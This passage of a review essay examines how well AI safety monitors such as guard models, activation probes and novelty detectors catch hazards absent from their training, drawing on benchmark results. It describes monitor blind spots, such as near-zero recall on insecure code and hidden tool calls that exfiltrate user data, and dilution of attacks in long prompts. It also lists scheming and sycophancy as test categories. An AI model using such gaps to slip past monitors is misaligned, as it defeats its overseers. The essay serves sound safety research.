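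| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone and never mentions it | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Asked to order a pizza, the assistant runs a mortgage calculator | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | The assistant completes a web app in a way that lets visitors tamper with its database | 0.0% |

The same guard had a recall of 90.8% on unsafe conversations of the kinds in its training data. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but this includes the 90.8%. The average over the seven withheld types is 31.3%. One of those types, jailbreaks, is a new attack style rather than a new failure, since the harms that jailbreaks disguise may have appeared in the training data. Without jailbreaks, the average is 29%.

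The two lowest results, on insecure code and missing tools, are worse than chance. A monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would catch about 20 of the 1,998 examples of insecure code, but the guard caught none. A likely reason for the result on missing tools is that every training conversation with a function call was labeled "safe", which made function calls a cue for that label.

### How new are the failures?

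To check whether the withheld failures had leaked into the guard's training data, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each failure and had it look for matches in samples of the training and test data. It found matches in 93–100% of the test conversations. In the training data, it found them in 0.3–2.9% of conversations for six of the failures and 7.8% for controlling. If the sample is representative, 7.8% would be about 6,600 conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to the language model's mistakes, but controlling also has by far the highest recall, so some of that recall may come from similar training examples.

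Another reason to be careful with the three highest-scoring response failures (controlling, sycophancy and scheming) is that their prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and some are already about violence or dishonesty. A guard could flag the praise for a murderer as encouragement of violence, a familiar failure, without being able to detect sycophancy. Another sycophantic answer in the benchmark tells a user that there's no need to check the calibration of new spark plugs, and praises the user's sharp mind for asking. Recall on answers like this one would be better evidence of generalization.

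The test sets also differ from ordinary conversations in format. Feng and colleagues show that lengths and reading levels overlap with those of the training data, but this rules out only the simplest cues. A monitor could still respond to others, such as the visible scratchpad in the scheming conversations. Testing it on harmless conversations with a scratchpad would show whether it responds to the scratchpad itself.

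### The safe-unsafe axis

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard along the two directions of greatest variation. Safe and unsafe conversations of the kinds seen in training fell mostly along a single line, which the researchers call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling responses also fell along this axis, but insecure code and both kinds of function-calling deception lay far from it.

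A guard built on contrastively learned representations usually ends in a linear probe, which helps explain why recall varies so much. If the probe's direction lies roughly along the safe-unsafe axis, movement perpendicular to that axis hardly changes the score. A conversation can therefore lie far from everything in the training data and still get the score of an ordinary safe one.

The plot shows only two dimensions, so it can't establish that this happens. Feng and colleagues also point out that a model may collapse distinctions that didn't matter in training, so a new failure could look familiar in the plot. Class collapse raises the same concern for contrastive encoders, though this guard was trained by classification.

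### Adding novelty detectors

A novelty detector could catch the failures that lie off the axis. Feng and colleagues tried two main kinds. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's last-token activation from those of safe training conversations. The other measures perplexity, which is high when a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations finds the new text hard to predict. They add the novelty score to the guard's score:

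$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. This choice uses no examples of the withheld failures.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the threshold is 6, and three inputs each have a guard score of −3. An ordinary safe conversation with a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 3 and passes. A hidden tool call with a distance of 95 gets 6.5, so the monitor flags it. The monitor also flags a harmless joke in Swahili, which has a distance of 100 and gets 7.

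To measure this cost, MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Monitor | Reported average recall | Average over the seven withheld types | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

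Perplexity alone provides more than half of the total gain, with a much smaller drop in performance on Swahili. It works well on sycophancy, where flattery makes many words improbable, but not on function-calling deception, where averaging over a long conversation hides the few odd tokens. Mahalanobis distance does better there, but only slightly in absolute terms. It raises recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 8.5% and on insecure code from 0.0% to 1.8%. The largest gain is on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%.

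Feng and colleagues correctly emphasize that the failures farthest from the axis have the largest relative gains from Mahalanobis distance, but any gain from zero is infinitely large in relative terms. On the Qwen guard in their plot, recall rose by 3 points on insecure code and by 22 on jailbreaks.

The gains also depend on the false-positive rate. At 0.5%, adding the detectors raised the reported average by one or two points, from 33.7% to at most 36.0%. At 2%, Mahalanobis distance raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. Few conversations determine these thresholds, since 0.5% of the 2,160 familiar safe ones is about 11.

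The result also depends on which activations are used to compute the distance. With the pretrained model's last-token activations, the average over the withheld types was 32.1%, hardly better than the guard alone. This differs from Uppaal and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can make text from a new source harder to detect, but fits their finding that fine-tuning helps detect new categories from a familiar source.

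Feng and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. It then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set instead of 98.4%, and average recall was unchanged at 44.8%. However, 7.6% is still several times the intended rate, and an operator would first have to find and label each new kind of harmless conversation. The added conversations might also make harmful conversations in Swahili look familiar to the detector, which MOOD can't measure because its failures aren't in Swahili.

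Two other approaches did worse. One trained five guards separately and used the highest of their scores for each conversation. Its average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard, because the five guards' scores were highly correlated and they usually missed the same failures. The other used a model trained to follow instructions, without special safety data, to judge conversations against a written set of rules. Its average recall was 18.2%, but it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, about five times as many as the single guard.

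### Does more varied training help?

A real guard is trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's guard. Feng and colleagues tested whether variety by itself improves generalization. Adding six of the withheld types to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh would not isolate the effect of variety, because the two function-calling sets resemble each other and training on one would help with the other even if variety had no effect.

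They therefore compared two ways of using the same six sets:

- **Union:** They train six guards, each on the original data plus one of the sets, and count a failure as caught if any of the six flags it.
- **All-but-one:** They train a single guard on the original data plus all six sets.

If hidden tool calls resemble missing tools, both the all-but-one guard and the six separate guards benefit, because both methods use the missing-tools data. Only the all-but-one guard can learn what different failures have in common. If it has only learned to recognize each known hazard individually, it should catch about as much as the six separate guards combined. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

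| Type kept out | Original training | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The single guard clearly beats the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but is about equal or somewhat worse on the other five types. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six base models, the single guard won every time only on scheming, by 5 to 34 points. It never won on controlling. With two of the Gemma models, the extra data reduced recall on controlling by about three points compared with the original training.

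Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. But the comparison probably puts the single guard at a disadvantage, because each of the six guards in the union has a threshold set to a 1% false-positive rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. A fairer test would lower the union's combined false-positive rate to 1%, and the single guard might then win more often.

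The all-but-one guards also averaged 51.8% recall over the seven types, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty detectors. Some of this improvement comes from similarity between test sets, so 51.8% isn't a fair estimate of recall on a truly isolated hazard. But a developer who can collect six new kinds of failure would probably gain more by training on them than by adding these detectors, and could do both.

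Adding the hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The guard may have learned something about deception, or the new examples may only have weakened the rule that conversations with function calls are safe. Matched negatives, such as honest reports of failed calls, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Larger models

The next table gives average recall over the seven withheld types for all six base models, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

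| Base model | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |

Larger guards do better on average, but the smallest Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperforms a guard without detectors on a model about 20 times its size. The exception is the largest Gemma model, where the detectors add almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, did not suit this model.

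The averages hide that detection of some failures did not improve with model size. All six guards caught 0.0% of the insecure code, and none caught more than 3.1% of either kind of function-calling deception. In the Qwen family, detection of scheming fell from 35.8% with the smallest model to 24.8% with the largest. The gains come mainly from jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling, which even the smallest guards partly detected. Feng and colleagues expect much larger production models to do better still. That is plausible for those three failures, but the results give no reason to expect it for insecure code, which no guard detected at any size. But the base models are several generations old, and a newer one may represent a security hole in a way that a guard can use more easily.

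The pretraining data for Gemma and Qwen almost certainly included text about insecure code, which makes the zero recall all the more striking.

### Other tests that withhold categories

Fomin ran a similar test on classifiers that use Llama 3.1 8B's activations. When one dataset of plain harmful requests was left out of training, the classifiers caught 71.1% of such requests on average. They caught only 44.6% when both datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, were left out. The two datasets lie close together in activation space, so training on either one makes the other easier to catch. Leaving out all the jailbreaks made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%). The rate for plain requests dropped even though the jailbreaks still in training presumably involved some of the same harms, in disguise.

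Withholding topics within one dataset is an easier test because the remaining topics supply prompts of similar style and format. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed several of WildGuardMix's 14 risk topics from training and found a notable drop on only one of them, copyright violations, to 62.2%. This suggests that a guard can extend to a new subject when little else changes, whereas most of MOOD's failures concern the assistant's behavior.

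Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, give the most encouraging results. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a written question about each conversation, such as whether it involves a cyberattack, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. Training on cyber harm alone produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did. Because the question describes the new task, this tests generalization to a hazard that is absent from training but named in the prompt.

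After training on the cyber question, a model also became more inclined to answer yes for chemical harms and misinformation, although the question was only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger treat this as an error because the model ignores its instructions, but it is the desired result for a filter meant to catch unforeseen harm. It is also some evidence that narrow labels can produce a broader rule. General instruction training afterwards largely removed the effect, so a developer who wants a guard to follow its written policy closely may lose some of this generalization.

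*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) reports a result much like the false alarms on Swahili. It tested novelty detectors built from safe data alone. One detector converts activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then uses the most frequently active features to measure how far an input lies from the nearest cluster of safe examples. Its AUROC was 0.86–0.94 on five models with at least eight billion parameters. With two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text added to the test, its AUROC was only 0.27–0.75 across all six of the paper's models.

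Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised this to 0.96–0.99. But the adjustment used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the harms were no longer unseen. Feng and colleagues' remedy needs only harmless examples, which makes it more useful before anyone has identified the hazard.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a commercial guard that sends novel material to human reviewers instead of blocking it. Several of them work for Sangfor, which sells the guard. The system computes each conversation's average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples and keeps conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data. It groups these into clusters, and once a cluster has at least 30 members, a reviewer decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. For a new harm,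 the system generates training examples, including harmless ones on the same topic, and retrains the guard.

This avoids treating every Swahili conversation as an attack, but a new hazard can pass until 30 similar requests have accumulated. Ming and colleagues also report that, in practice, customers are the main source of information about new harm categories. One bank, for example, noticed that the guard had let through requests for help with gambling.

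## Safety probes under changes of context length and model version

A probe trained on malware requests may still miss one that is in a very long prompt, or one sent after the developer updates the model whose activations the probe reads. In both cases, the activations differ from those in training even though the hazard is the same.

A failure caused by longer context can look like a failure on a new hazard. Suppose a probe detects 90% of malware requests in short prompts and 10% of stalking requests buried in long documents. The low figure may be due to the length of the documents rather than the type of hazard. Finding out would require testing the probe on stalking requests in short prompts and on malware requests in long documents. The two failures also need different remedies, since more examples of stalking won't help a probe that can't detect any harmful request in a long document.

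### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes at Google DeepMind on a single hazard, requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data consisted of short prompts and conversations with several turns. The tests added three conditions that were absent from training:

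- prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly program code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code;
- harmful requests altered by publicly known jailbreaks;
- harmful requests that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had worked into a story.

The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average. A request of 100 tokens makes up half of a 200-token prompt but only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average there. An attention probe instead learns which tokens should count most. In a simplified form, its score is

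$$\sum_j \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $a_j$ determines its weight. Suppose $a_j$ is 5 for each of the 100 tokens in the request and 0 for all others. The request then gets 99% of the weight in the 200-token prompt but 1.6% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

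| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token scores, trained as an attention probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest token scores, 20 sets of scores added | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
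| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive and worked only slightly better on them than the window design. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at ones that use the highest token scores.

The requests in the long prompts came from a different set than the short attacks, so the window probe may have missed fewer of them because they were easier to detect. The difference in requests can't plausibly explain a rise from 10% to 88%. Kramár and colleagues also set every threshold on short prompts, and a higher threshold might have prevented some of the false alarms on long ones.

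The window probe still missed 42% of attacks hidden in stories and 26% of those that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same inputs, missed 21% and 14% respectively. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

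The probe did surprisingly well on the known jailbreaks, missing only 2.4% of them. It missed 8.6% of the short attacks, which were the same requests without the jailbreaks. Adding a jailbreak therefore made a request easier to detect, perhaps because the probe responds to the jailbreak text itself. Adding the same jailbreaks to harmless requests would test this explanation.

Every attack in these tests was a cyberattack, so the results can't show whether any of the probes would recognize stalking. But they suggest that some failures on new hazards may come from averaging over long contexts rather than from the hazard being new. Feng and colleagues' perplexity detector, for example, did poorly on deceptive function calls because it averaged over long conversations. A detector that looked at short windows might have caught more of these calls.

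### From synthetic prompts to real conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests probes on text from new sources rather than text of a different length. The probes detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts, and the researchers used a classifier based on word counts to remove prompts whose label could be guessed from words such as "trivial". They tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included medical records, conversations with tool calls and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

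Probes using activations from Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They recommend using probes as a first filter, with a false-positive rate of perhaps 20–40%, and checking the flagged cases with a model that uses more compute.

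This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from synthetic text to other sources, but it doesn't test unseen hazards. The researchers didn't withhold any kind of harm from training, and many high-stakes conversations aren't harmful requests. The tests are also easier than real traffic, because GPT-4o provided the labels for both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded every example it labeled ambiguous.

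The best way to combine tokens was different here. Probes that averaged over the whole conversation did better than those that used the highest token or window score, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole context. An operator therefore can't expect one design to suit every hazard. Detecting a single request hidden in a codebase requires a narrow window, but a probe may need the whole conversation to detect a plan spread over many turns.

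Handwritten examples showed that cue words could still mislead the attention probe. It classified a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". In another example, the word "jammer" got a high harm score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. The score for a request for instructions on harassing people also fell when the request came after one for a Barcelona itinerary, so dilution can occur even in a short prompt.

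Labeled examples from the deployment setting helped the probes a lot. Adding just 32 improved their average AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed the best language model that had only been prompted. An operator can collect such examples in advance for a new format, but not for a hazard nobody has thought of.

### Changing the model

A probe's direction applies only to the activations of the model it was trained on. After that model is updated, the same request may produce different activations, and the old direction may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Stored prototypes have the same problem. A guard model with its own encoder avoids it because updating the chatbot doesn't change the guard's encoder.

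Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from unit-length embeddings produced by two small Qwen models, then perturbed the test embeddings without retraining the classifier. They report that a perturbation of magnitude 0.02, "≈ 1° angular drift", lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, and that the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors.

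For the random noise they used, one degree is wrong. Their formula is

$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\|z + \varepsilon\|}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

so $\sigma = 0.02$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, not the length of the whole disturbance. With 896 coordinates, that length is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} = 0.60$. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about 31°. The detailed results give an AUROC of 0.4975 at $\sigma = 0.028$, which corresponds to 40°. The classifier therefore failed under a large disturbance, not a tiny one.

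Sahoo and colleagues also added one fixed vector to every embedding, and in that case a magnitude of 0.02 does correspond to about one degree. But adding the same vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores equally, apart from a slight effect of rescaling, so AUROC should barely change. They nevertheless report AUROCs of roughly 0.46–0.52 for all types of disturbance at the largest magnitude, which their formulas don't explain.

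Their explanation for the effect of random noise is also incomplete. They estimate that at $\sigma = 0.02$ the classifier's squared signal is 2.79 times the noise variance. If the scores are normally distributed, this would lower AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.80. The classifier may be more fragile than the estimate implies because it first divides each coordinate by its usual spread, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

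Random noise is a poor model of an update. It moves two nearly identical comments in unrelated directions and destroys information, so even a retrained classifier would do worse. A real update probably moves similar comments in similar ways, so a new probe could recover most of the accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real update, and they acknowledge that real changes may look different and that they don't know how large these usually are.

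The missing experiment is to train a probe on one version of a model, then test it on the next version alongside a new probe trained there. If only the old probe fails, the relevant direction has moved. If both fail, the new version may no longer encode the distinction linearly. Maruyama and Pace's OLMo checkpoints would suit this test. They found that the arrangement of harm directions changed little after early pretraining, but they computed new directions at each checkpoint, so an old probe could still have failed.

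Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction training makes toxic comments harder to separate, because the classes were about 20% less distinct in their instruction-tuned model. But that model has four billion parameters and the model they compared it with has 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

Their warning about confidence holds whatever the size of the disturbance. A linear classifier assigns high confidence to inputs far from its boundary, and a disturbance can push a toxic comment far onto the safe side. Accuracy fell to 52%, no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitors only confidence could easily miss such a failure. Testing the probe on a fixed set of labeled known hazards after every update would reveal it, but wouldn't reveal a failure on an unseen hazard, because the set contains none.

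### What developers report about monitors in use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it.

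In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic considers monitors of internal activations increasingly urgent. Developers can also monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Many monitoring techniques are new, and their efficacy and limits are "poorly understood", according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute.

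These statements are good evidence that developers find such monitors affordable and useful enough to run, but much weaker evidence of how well the monitors detect unseen hazards. People can record only the failures they notice and simulate only the attacks they think of. A monitor's detection count also leaves out any new hazards it misses.

Audits of random traffic can find hazards the monitor missed, but finding rare ones requires very large samples. If reviewers check 3,000 random conversations that the monitor passed and find nothing wrong, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 misses per million such conversations. The reviewers also have to be able to recognize the new hazard.

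Developers could provide better evidence by keeping dated copies of each monitor. When a new type of incident is discovered, they would run a copy that predates the discovery on examples of the incident and publish the recall and false-positive rate. They would also run that copy on known hazards in the same kind of conversation, to separate the effect of the hazard's novelty from the effects of changes in length or format.
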